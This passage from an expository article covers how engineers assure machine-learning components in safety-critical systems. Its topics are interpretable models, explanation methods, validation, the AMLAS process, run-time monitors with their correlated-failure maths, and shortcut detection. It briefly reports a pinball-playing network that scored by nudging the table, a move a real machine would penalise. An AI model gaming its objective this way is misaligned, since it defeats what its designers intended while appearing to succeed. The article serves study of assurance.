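Park's version improves on both standard types, but its 71.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well below the 84% of the provably robust network described earlier, which had already lost some accuracy. The networks differ in design, so this comparison is rough.

Espinosa Zarlenga attributes much of the loss in accuracy to missing concepts. A model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is not among its concepts. The concepts should cover everything in the image that helps predict the answer, but they rarely do. Labelling every image with many concepts is also expensive. Some developers use other AI models to choose and label the concepts, but the resulting classifiers still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks.

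### What reviewers still have to supply

The National Academies committee describes the goal for safety-critical systems as a guarantee that every relationship a model has learned has a causal basis. A readable model does not provide this guarantee, because its curves still show correlations. The asthma graph alarmed people who already knew that asthma is dangerous. The same model's risk curve jumps at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not determine why. Retirement and a change of insurance might explain the first jump. The second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but it could also be an artefact of the model.

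Experts also have to judge how far to raise the asthma curve. The pneumonia data cannot show this, because most of the asthmatics received intensive care.

Correlated features make individual curves harder to trust. Suppose two sensors measure the same speed and always agree in the training data. These three models then give identical outputs:

2*x*₁, *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 5*x*₁ − 3*x*₂.

Three models that estimate risk from two sensors can be equally accurate on the training data but use the sensors differently. The first model does not use the second sensor, the second gives both sensors equal weight, and the third seems to show that a higher reading from the second sensor lowers the risk. Which model's curves a reviewer sees therefore depends on details of the training method. The choice matters if a sensor fails. When both sensors read 10, all three models give 20. If the second sensor drops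 to 0 while the first stays at 10, the models give 20, 10 and 50 respectively.

For the same reason, deleting a term may not remove its influence. In the heart attack study, the EBM's detection rate for past heart attacks averaged 12.8 percentage points higher in men than in women. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because other features differ between men and women. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced it to 1.0 point by also adjusting the baseline score for each sex. Setting a different alert threshold for each sex worked about as well on an opaque model, so narrowing the gap did not require a readable model.

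Concept bottlenecks have a further problem called leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose a soft bottleneck gives the concept "upright" a probability of 0.91 for pedestrians and 0.93 for signposts. A reviewer would read both numbers as "upright", but the second stage can use the difference to tell pedestrians from signposts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classified people as male or female and encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage as a form of shortcut learning.

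Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make the model less accurate. One warning sign is that the model predicts better from its estimated concepts than anyone could from the true ones. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correcting a concept in a leaking model can make its answer worse, because the correction erases the hidden information. Hard bottlenecks reduce leakage, but in Park's tests they were 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points less accurate than soft ones.

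Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign because it makes up for missing concepts, and that training can preserve the benefit of corrections. This may be a reasonable trade for accuracy, but a safety reviewer who reads the concepts would still not see everything the model's answer depends on. When concepts are missing, removing the leakage would leave the model without information it needs.

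The simpler readable models are of little use for raw images. An additive model of a high-definition colour frame would have more than six million curves, each showing how the brightness of one colour at one pixel affects the score. A reviewer could read any of these curves but could not judge whether it was right, because a pedestrian can appear anywhere in the frame and in clothes of any colour. Using fewer pixels would not help, and Rudin agrees that sparsity makes no sense for pixels. The case for readable models is therefore strongest where each input has a meaning, as with patient records or the five inputs of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and weakest for camera-based perception.

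## The case for explaining opaque models

Supporters of post-hoc explanation begin with the tasks where readable models work worst. They argue that a car that recognises pedestrians by camera needs a deep network, so its developers should learn enough about the network to find its faults, restrict its use and investigate accidents. They can accept Rudin's objection that an explanation leaves things out if it reveals something that tests would miss.

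SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) argues that if nobody can see why a network made a decision, engineers cannot find the cause of a malfunction and operators have no basis for challenging the decision. German academics wrote the roadmap with experts from companies such as Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen.

In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) describe networks used during the pandemic to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did very well on benchmarks, but they were often detecting features of the hospital, such as medical devices. Known explanation methods might have exposed this. The researchers want engineers to study individual trained models, not just types of model. This fits D'Amour and colleagues' finding that copies trained with the same code can behave differently,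 so an explanation of one copy may not hold for another.

*Explainable AI* (2026) compares explaining a model to structural inspection, because an explanation concerns why the model behaves as it does and not only how well it did in past tests. Developers of a pedestrian detector have no way to show that it is perfect. This answers an objection the paper raises, that nobody would need to understand a perfect model because it would never fail.

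### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates an opaque model near a single input. Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, so it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. For a camera image, the steps are:

1. Divide the image into patches and make many copies, each with some patches hidden at random.
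2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the network's output from a small number of patches.

The patches with the largest coefficients count as the most important.

Suppose a detector gives a probability of 0.9 that a pedestrian is present if it can see the head, the legs or both, and 0.1 if it can see neither. With equal weight on all four combinations, the best linear formula is

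*g* = 0.3 + 0.4 × head + 0.4 × legs,

where "head" and "legs" are 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. According to this formula, hiding the legs lowers the probability by 0.4. In fact, hiding only the legs changes nothing, because the head is enough. LIME assumes that the model is roughly linear near the input, and here it is not. If the engineers instead gave almost all the weight to copies with at most one part hidden, both coefficients would be close to zero.

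The formula also gives the full image a probability of 1.1, which is impossible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two ways to avoid this. Engineers can fit the formula to the unbounded score that the model converts into a probability, or map the formula's output into the range from 0 to 1. In both cases, the coefficients no longer show directly how much the probability changes.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME depends on a random sample of neighbouring inputs, so two runs can produce different explanations of the same output. Images with hidden patches may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's outputs for them may not reflect how it treats real scenes.

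### Dividing the credit between features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. The credit for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *n* is the number of features, the sum covers every set *S* of features that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The second bracket is therefore the change from adding feature *i*, and the first bracket weights that change so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

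In an invented example, a network estimates the risk of pneumonia from an X-ray that shows a cloudy patch on the lung and a hospital's metal token in the corner.

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Cloudy patch | 30% |
| Token | 60% |
| Both | 90% |

With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of ½:

φ(patch) = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 60) = 25 points

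φ(token) = ½ × (60 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 30) = 55 points

The credits add up to 80 points, the difference between 10% and 90%. The token gets more than twice as much credit as the patch, so a reviewer has good reason to suspect a shortcut.

With 20 features there are about a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

The main difficulty is the condition that "only the features in *S* are known", because a network needs a value for every input and the software has to fill in the unknown ones. Suppose the earlier model, which calculates 2*x*₁ and ignores the second of two matching speed sensors, receives readings that average 5. When both sensors read 10, the output is 20, which is 10 above its average. One method fills in the unknown reading at random from the whole data set. This gives the first sensor all 10 points of credit, but it feeds the model pairs of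 readings that never occur together. Another method uses only readings that occur together with the known one. This gives each sensor 5 points, although the model does not use the second.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that disputes over sampling are often about what the explanation should explain. One method describes what the model does with its inputs, while another describes what can be inferred about the output from each reading. An investigator who wants to know whether a broken second sensor affected the output needs the first method.

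### Heat maps and counterfactual examples

A gradient-based heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel by how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change in that pixel. For a model *f* and a pixel *xᵢ*, this response is the gradient ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*. Training uses similar calculations to adjust a network's weights, so a heat map takes little extra computing.

Gradients would expose the fault that coverage tests missed in the earlier alarm network, which should treat its two sensors alike but has *w* = 0.6. The gradient for *a* is 1 when *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, but if the readings are swapped, the gradient for *b* is only 0.6. Engineers can also calculate gradients for a network with millions of weights, but they rarely know what the right values would be for a pedestrian detector.

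Because the gradient measures the effect of only tiny changes, it can miss important features. Once a detector's score has levelled off near its maximum, changing any one pixel has almost no effect, even if the score depends on the person's outline. Some methods therefore average each pixel's gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank image to the real one, then multiply that average by the pixel's total change. The result then depends on which blank image is used. If it is black, black pixels get no credit, even if they belong to the pedestrian's coat.

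A counterfactual example is a slightly altered input that gets a different answer. The search is for the *x*′ that

minimises the distance between *x* and *x*′, subject to *c*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*),

where *c* is the class that the network assigns. SafeTRANS calls this kind of explanation "happens unless", as opposed to "happens because". If a detector misses a woman in a dark coat but finds her once the coat is lighter, engineers know what to test next.

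The method assumes that the altered input could occur in practice. For images, the smallest effective change is often faint noise that no camera would record. An image generator can keep the changes plausible, as in Bender and colleagues' work on shortcuts, but it may change several things at once. The search also cannot guarantee that no smaller change exists, whereas a verified explanation comes with a proof.

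### Human concepts and internal circuits

Explanations based on pixels can be hard to interpret, so another group of methods tests for concepts that people recognise. To test whether a melanoma detector relies on violet ink, engineers collect photographs with and without ink and record the values inside one layer of the network. They fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups, which gives a direction in those values that represents ink. They then calculate, for each of a set of melanoma photographs, whether a small step in that direction would raise the melanoma score. If it would for 80 out of 100 photographs, the concept score for ink is 0.8. Repeating the procedure with random groups of photographs shows what concept scores can arise by chance.

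The test assumes that the network represents ink as a single direction and that the two groups of photographs differ only in the ink. If most of the inked photographs came from one clinic, the direction may partly represent that clinic's camera. Engineers also have to think of a concept before they can test for it.

A simpler method, probing, checks only whether a concept can be read from the network's internal values. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept.

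Circuit analysis looks for the parts of a network that carry out a particular step. Biecek and colleagues compare it to brain research, in which damage to one region reveals what that region did. In activation patching, engineers intervene on one part of the network and observe the effect. Suppose a detector scores 0.9 for a street with a pedestrian and 0.1 for the same street without one. The engineers run it on the empty street but replace one neuron's value with the value from the other image. If the score rises to 0.7, that neuron restores

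(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 75%

of the difference. They repeat this for other neurons and for the connections between them until they have a circuit that accounts for most of the behaviour.

This is direct evidence of cause and effect inside the network, but it can mislead. If two parts do the same job, disabling either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Replacing a value can also put the network into a state that no real image produces. Even when the analysis works, it covers only the behaviour under study.

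### Using explanations in a safety case

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi and colleagues (2026) searched four automated-driving standards and guidance documents for explicit or implicit requirements to provide explanatory evidence. One, ISO/PAS 8800, treats explainability as a safety-related property and lists counterfactual analysis among its techniques. But safety standards describe the required result without prescribing a method, so developers have to judge which explanations would count as evidence.

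Before approval, developers might want to claim that a pedestrian detector responds to people and not to their surroundings. Even a hundred heat maps that highlight the pedestrian are weak support for this claim, because the next image may be different. A heat map that highlights a hedge is more useful, because engineers can then remove the hedge from many images and measure how the detector's score changes. The safety case can cite that measurement as evidence, so the heat map only needs to suggest what to test.

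*Explainable AI* proposes checking explanations against physical laws. If a model predicts braking distance, for instance, its explanations should show that the distance increases with speed. This works best where engineers already know the relationship, so it offers little help with pedestrians.

Explanations can also help developers find the kinds of input on which a model performs poorly. Most of the pedestrian images that SMIRK's anomaly detector wrongly rejected showed the construction worker, but the test results did not show why. If counterfactual images showed that his clothing was responsible, the developers could collect more images of people in work clothes, or exclude roadworks from the operational design domain until they had done so.

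During operation, an explanation can help a person decide whether to accept an output. A system that recommends an airport for an emergency diversion could show that it chose one for its long runway, and a pilot who knew that the runway was closed would reject the advice. Some systems must act too quickly for this. SMIRK acts when a collision is less than four seconds away, so the driver would not have time to read an explanation.

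After an accident, investigators can run the same version of the network on the recorded images and test what would have changed its output. EASA therefore wants developers to provide a way to record the sequence of inputs and outputs, in crashworthy memory if the system is on an aircraft. The recording also has to cover the system's interactions with its users, since the model's output may be only part of the cause.

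### Questioning a model or trusting it

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, divide explainable AI into two cultures. RED explanations help researchers and developers question a model, find its bugs and learn from it. BLUE explanations serve human values and the people affected by a model. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) explains that RED stands for research on data, exploring models and debugging models, while BLUE is drawn from responsible models, legal issues, trust in predictions and ethical issues. Biecek and Samek consider RED explanations neglected and necessary for safety.

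Whether an explanation succeeds depends on its purpose. An explanation meant for an engineer succeeds if it exposes a fault, which should lower confidence in the model, while one designed to win trust succeeds if users accept the output, even when the output is wrong. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes an early version of this problem. The first expert systems followed hand-written rules and explained their decisions by listing those rules. Designers found this inadequate and added justifications for each decision. Researchers argued that the justifications made people more willing to adopt the systems, but justifying a decision can turn into persuasion.

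EASA's guidance treats explanation as only one of several influences on trust, along with users' experience and the system's reliability. It notes that users need warnings about malfunctions, even though these warnings will not increase their trust in the system. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference, lists both too much and too little trust among the problems AI can create.

### EASA's two audiences

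EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The right detail and timing depend on the audience, so the agency distinguishes two kinds of explainability.

Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need detail about the model's inner workings. EASA's reasons for it include:

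- establishing causal relationships between the model's input and output
- finding the model's limits and helping to fix it
- revealing bias in the data or the model
- identifying and explaining errors or poor performance in parts of the input space
- supporting certification, continuous monitoring and accident investigation

Operational explainability is for end users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. It should help them anticipate the system's behaviour, understand its decisions and develop trust in it. EASA expects designers to balance the detail of an explanation against the mental effort of understanding it. A system that helps users choose an action needs explanations beyond what existing design rules require, but one that only improves what they perceive, such as a better traffic display, does not.

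*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of explanation, separating those for developers from those for governance and maintenance after operation. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed new issue of the guidance that would extend it to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposal still separates explanations for developers from those for end users.

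In its guidance, EASA makes learning assurance (the checks on data, training and performance) a precondition for explainability, which it calls impractical without those checks. It does not offer explanation as a substitute for other evidence.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

The first reason on EASA's list concerns causes within the model. Engineers can establish these by changing one input, holding the others constant and running the model again. Most explanation methods describe or approximate how the output depends on the inputs in this sense. An input that changes the prediction may not cause the outcome in the world, so *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* asks researchers to state whether they are explaining the model's prediction or the real quantity it predicts.

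An explanation can describe a network accurately and still be misleading about medicine. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma died less often because they received intensive care. A perfect explanation of a network that had learned this pattern would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death. That would be true of the network, because deleting "asthma" from a patient's record would raise the predicted risk, but it would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects patients. The network contains no record of the intensive care, so a reviewer has to learn about it from the hospital.

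## The case for measured performance and containment

An accurate explanation of a model may still not show whether it is safe to use. Some researchers therefore take approaches that do not require anyone to understand the model. Some judge an opaque model by how well it performs in demanding tests. Others assume the model will sometimes fail and design the rest of the system to prevent an accident when it does.

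### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London compares opaque models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Experience and trials justify using such drugs, even without a theory of how they work.

Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that when causes are poorly understood, test results are a better reason for trust than an explanation. A hospital that rejects a more accurate model because nobody understands how it works accepts missed diagnoses for an unmeasured benefit. Doctors' judgement is often opaque too, and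 it is harder to test than a model.

London argues that the error in the asthma case would have been to let the model decide whom to admit, a task nobody had tested it on. London wants regulators to limit each model to uses for which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

The argument is weaker where engineers understand the causes. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers can calculate whether a bridge will carry its load. Flight control and braking are more like structural engineering. Recognising a pedestrian is more like medicine, because nobody has a theory that links the pixels in an image to the presence of a person.

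### Doubts about explaining single cases

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health, and colleagues argue that current explanation methods offer false hope and that rigorous validation should come first. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises part of this argument before answering it. Explanations may help people study a model's general behaviour, but a doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, and so falls back on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, for instance, the doctor does not know whether the model responded to the kidney's shape or to something irrelevant in the same place.

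Ghassemi had already warned that explanations can cause too much trust, in a September 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. Experts rated medical advice they believed came from a machine as less reliable than human advice, but they were as likely as non-experts to base their decisions on it. Ghassemi also cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the model's formula. That result counts against readable models as well as post-hoc explanations.

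Ghassemi still sees a role for transparency. Doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population, and auditors can use explanations to look for bias. This is close to Biecek and Samek's view that explanations should help people question a model.

### What rigorous validation includes

Such validation starts with a held-out test. People other than the developers also need to test the model at sites that supplied none of its training data, as the Michigan team did with Epic's sepsis model.

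Assessors need separate results for each group of patients and each operating condition. A melanoma detector that found only 45% of cancers in dark-skinned patients but 95% in everyone else would still find 90% overall if dark-skinned patients had a tenth of the cancers. Stress tests then show when the detector becomes unreliable, for instance how blurred a photograph has to be.

Finally, a prospective trial follows new patients and compares care that uses the model with ordinary care. It should measure patient outcomes, because an accurate model may not help patients. For example, a correct sepsis alert is of little use if the doctor has already given antibiotics.

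### AMLAS, stage by stage

Test results become part of a safety case only when developers connect them to hazards. The SMIRK team did this using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method's six stages with a stop-sign detector.

| Stage | What developers do | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
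| 1. Scope | Derive the component's safety requirements from those of the system | Limits on missed signs, on false detections (under 1% of frames) and on errors in position (1.2 metres) |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measures of performance and robustness | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions |
| 3. Data | Show that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Remove German signs that do not apply in Britain, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
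| 4. Learning | Justify the design choices and test candidate models | Choose the candidate with the best balance of missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data kept from its developers, and prove properties where possible | Find how much fog the detector can tolerate |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model on its real hardware and monitor it in use | Repeat the tests after compressing the network for the car's computer |

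At each stage, the developers fill in a template for part of the safety case, so a reviewer can follow the argument from a hazard, such as driving through a stop sign, to a particular test result.

Much can go wrong in the second stage, when the original requirements are translated into a single score. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, so a good score could conceal a poor result on one of these. The developers therefore also have to show that a score of 0.90 is enough to meet all three original requirements. The listed conditions include four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the third stage requires images of every one that can occur.

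In the fifth stage, the testers choose difficult but realistic images, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The failure rate on these images therefore isn't an estimate of the failure rate on ordinary roads. To find the detector's limit, the testers add increasing amounts of artificial fog until its score falls below 0.90. The developers then have to show that fog in normal operation stays below the amount that caused the drop.

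Monitoring in the last stage covers the requirements as well as the model. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose users found a hazard that the original analysis missed. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would have scored that output as a success.

Developers can complete all six stages without reading the model's decision rule. But if they leave a condition off their list, they may never test for it, and the model could pass every stage while relying on a shortcut nobody suspected. Paterson and colleagues say it remains an open question how to define precise safety metrics, justify the choice of data and monitor whether the evidence still holds. They also want developers to combine AMLAS with guidance on the safety of the whole system.

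### Why supporters of explanation still object

Cinà and colleagues reply that developers can both test a model thoroughly and explain it. They consider the comparison with medicines misleading. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because users have to know something about how such a complex device works to control its failures. They also think doctors' acceptance of unexplained drugs is no reason to stop looking for explanations.

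Evidence from one trial may also go out of date sooner for a model than for a drug. A lithium tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on local equipment and record-keeping, and an update can change the model itself.

The strongest objection is that a trial may reveal a dangerous rule only by harming patients. Cinà and colleagues point out that explanations could help developers discard a clinically implausible model before a trial begins. A doctor who could read the pneumonia model, for example, would have seen the asthma rule before any patient enrolled. A trial of 2,000 pneumonia patients might include 100 with asthma, half of them treated according to the model. If its advice doubled their death rate from 6% to 12%, about six of those 50 would die instead of three. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial might harm patients without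 revealing the problem.

London's rule would keep the model out of use until someone had tested it on admissions, but someone would still have to run that test. The objection is weaker where people cannot understand the explanation, as is often the case with images. Whether a person makes the final decision also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

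### Checking each action before it happens

Engineers who use containment assume that testing has not found every fault. In a run-time assurance design, the opaque component can only propose actions. A simple monitor checks each proposed action before it takes effect, and a simple fallback takes control if the action could be dangerous. Engineers verify both the monitor and the fallback by conventional methods. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017, describes this arrangement for aircraft that contain complex functions.

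Take a delivery drone that must stay inside a permitted area. A learned planner proposes a speed every half second. Let *d* be the distance to the boundary, *v* the proposed speed towards it, *t* the time until the next check and *a* the deceleration that the brakes can always achieve. If the drone reaches each proposed speed at once, the monitor can accept a proposal whenever

*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

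The first term on the right is the distance the drone covers before the next check, and the second is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, these are 10 and 50 metres, so the drone must be at least 60 metres from the boundary.

At 65 metres from the boundary, the monitor accepts the proposal. Half a second later the drone is at 55 metres, and the planner again proposes 20 metres per second. This time the monitor rejects the proposal, and the fallback brings the drone to a stop after another 50 metres, 5 metres short of the boundary.

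Every accepted proposal leaves the drone enough room to stop at the next check, so it can never cross the boundary. This holds even if the planner's proposals are random, because the proof does not depend on how the planner works. It does depend on the brakes, the monitor's code and the measured position. If the satellite position can be wrong by 3 metres, for example, engineers have to add 3 metres to the limit.

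The guarantee covers only the hazard the engineers wrote down. A poor planner could fly to the boundary on every trip and never deliver a parcel. The monitor also would not prevent a collision with a crane inside the permitted area.

### Dependability from the whole system

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the general argument for such designs in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. The people who build and assess a critical system need a nearly complete understanding of how it works, how it could cause harm and what prevents that harm. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding impossible for learned components, so they would design the system to depend on those components as little as possible. They contrast this approach with the "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to assure the learned components themselves.

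Bloomfield and Rushby's later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), urges engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". It recommends that policymakers encourage or require external monitoring, fail-safe mechanisms, diverse components and partitioning, which stops a fault in one part from spreading to others. These measures matter most in high-risk applications.

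Bloomfield and Rushby therefore agree with Rudin that people have to understand whatever safety depends on. Rudin would make the model readable, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would make safety depend on something simpler than the model. They disagree with those who would rely on measured performance, because they think testing alone is not enough for a critical system.

### Multiplying small failure rates

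The numerical case for a monitor looks impressive. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act correctly. If the model makes an unsafe proposal on one demand in 1,000, and the monitor misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000, then an unsafe action gets through on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of demands. Two components of modest quality seem to make a very reliable system.

The calculation is correct only if the monitor is as good on the occasions when the model fails as it is in general. Suppose both rely on cameras and both fail only in fog, which is present on 1% of demands. In fog, the model makes an unsafe proposal one time in ten, and the monitor misses one unsafe proposal in ten. Averaged over all weather, each still has a failure rate of 1% × 10%, or one in 1,000. But an unsafe action now gets through on

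1% × 10% × 10% = 1/10,000

of demands, a hundred times as often as the simple product suggests.

If fog were present on 0.1% of demands and both components always failed in fog but never otherwise, each would again fail on one demand in 1,000 on average. Unsafe actions would then get through on one demand in 1,000, as often as with no monitor.

Engineers could easily make this mistake by testing the monitor separately from the model. If they gave it unsafe proposals in a normal mix of weather, they would measure a miss rate of one in 1,000. They need the miss rate for the model's actual failures, which all happen in fog. In the first fog example, that rate is one in ten.

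The general formula is

*P*(both fail) = *p* × *q* + cov(*p*_c, *q*_c),

where *p* and *q* are the average failure rates of the model and the monitor, and *p*_c and *q*_c are their rates in condition *c*, assuming that they fail independently within each condition. The covariance is positive if the same conditions are difficult for both. It can also be negative. A monitor that uses radar may work well in fog and make most of its errors in clear weather, when the camera is reliable. The combined failure rate could then be lower than one in a million. A monitor with a different kind of sensor can therefore be worth more than one with a better average score.

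### Why perception is harder to contain

The drone's monitor can check a route without being able to plan one, because it needs only a position, a speed and a boundary that engineers have specified. A monitor for a pedestrian detector, however, would have to detect pedestrians itself.

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) trace the difficulty to the system's model of the world. A self-driving car builds a model of the road, other vehicles and people nearby, then uses it to choose an action. Engineers can build a reliable monitor that checks each proposed action against this model and rejects those that would cause a collision. But if the perception system has left a pedestrian out of the model, the monitor will treat the road as clear and approve the action.

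The monitor could instead use a simpler source of information. The simplest automatic emergency braking needs only a radar and equations for the car's motion, so engineers can assure it for a narrow purpose, such as preventing forward collisions on motorways below a certain speed. But like SMIRK, it may cause a rear-end collision by braking unnecessarily, or by braking hard where slowing down earlier would have been enough. Unlike a drone, which can often stop safely in the air, a car on a busy road may have no action that is safe in every situation.

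Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting another layer between the main system and the emergency brake. In their example, the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The intermediate layer, which also uses machine learning but builds a simpler picture of the road, detects only a possible hazard and makes the car change lanes, so the emergency brake is not needed. The developers do not have to prove that this layer ensures safety, only that it reduces how often the emergency brake acts.

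A vehicle could also have separate emergency systems for motorways and city traffic, with a selector that activates the right one. The selector would probably need machine learning too, but telling a motorway from a city street is much easier than recognising everything on either.

In the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby hope to assure the car's picture of the world. Current networks work backwards from an image to the objects that produced it. The car would instead use its existing picture to predict what the sensors should detect next, and correct the picture when the prediction is wrong. If a pedestrian beside the road suddenly disappeared from the detector's output, the large prediction error would trigger a slower, more careful analysis. They present this as a direction for research, so developers cannot yet cite it as a method in a safety case.

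For now, a monitor for perception often has to be a learned model itself, which gives supporters of interpretable models their best argument against containment. Engineers can read two conventional programs to see whether both depend on the same sensor or assumption, but they cannot read two neural networks to see whether both rely on the same shortcut, even if different teams built them from different data. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components generally make a system more reliable, but say it is difficult to show that they help in a particular case, or by how much. Developers would have to measure how often the two networks fail together, which takes far more testing than measuring the failure rate of either one.

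## Do explanations reveal reliance on the wrong features?

If explanations reliably showed which features a network uses, engineers could check whether a detector and its learned monitor rely on the same shortcut. Biecek and colleagues are hopeful that a detailed enough analysis of a model can detect its shortcuts. Researchers have tested this claim since 2016, often by training a model to use a known shortcut and checking whether an explanation, or a person reading one, identifies it.

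### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a test with a deliberately bad classifier. LIME fits a simple formula around one input. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the model learned to answer "wolf" for pictures with snow or a light background. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the other two labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students judged the model before and after seeing which parts of each picture LIME marked as important.

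| Students who | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but 12 students had already worked out the answer from the pictures. No comparison group looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

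Another experiment by LIME's designers more closely resembles a choice developers face. They trained two classifiers to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first was trained on messages that included headers and authors' names, and the second on messages with many such words removed. The first classifier scored higher on held-out messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a new collection of religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%). The researchers then showed explanations of the classifiers' predictions to people recruited online, with 100 people for each way of presenting the explanations. These people knew a little about religion but had no special knowledge of machine learning. Most picked the classifier that did better on the websites, whereas a developer who relied on the held-out score would have picked the other. The task suited explanations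 well because anyone can see that an author's name is a poor guide to a message's subject.

In both experiments, the researchers knew about the shortcut beforehand. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported one that nobody had noticed. The study compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate. For pictures of horses, the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source.

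The researchers then tested what the heat maps suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" response but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Heat maps also showed that a network that played a pinball video game at above human level ignored the flippers. The researchers watched the games and found that the network nudged the table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong nudges.

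The medical case most relevant to safety comes from *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Developers of COVID-19 detectors had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained on such data had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere.

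Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. An image generator that turned negative X-rays into positive ones altered some of the same features. DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the letters between X-rays, which affected the networks' scores. They warn that testing at another hospital is not enough to rule out such shortcuts, because some of them may work there too. Explanations can therefore help find shortcuts that even a careful external test would miss.

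### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

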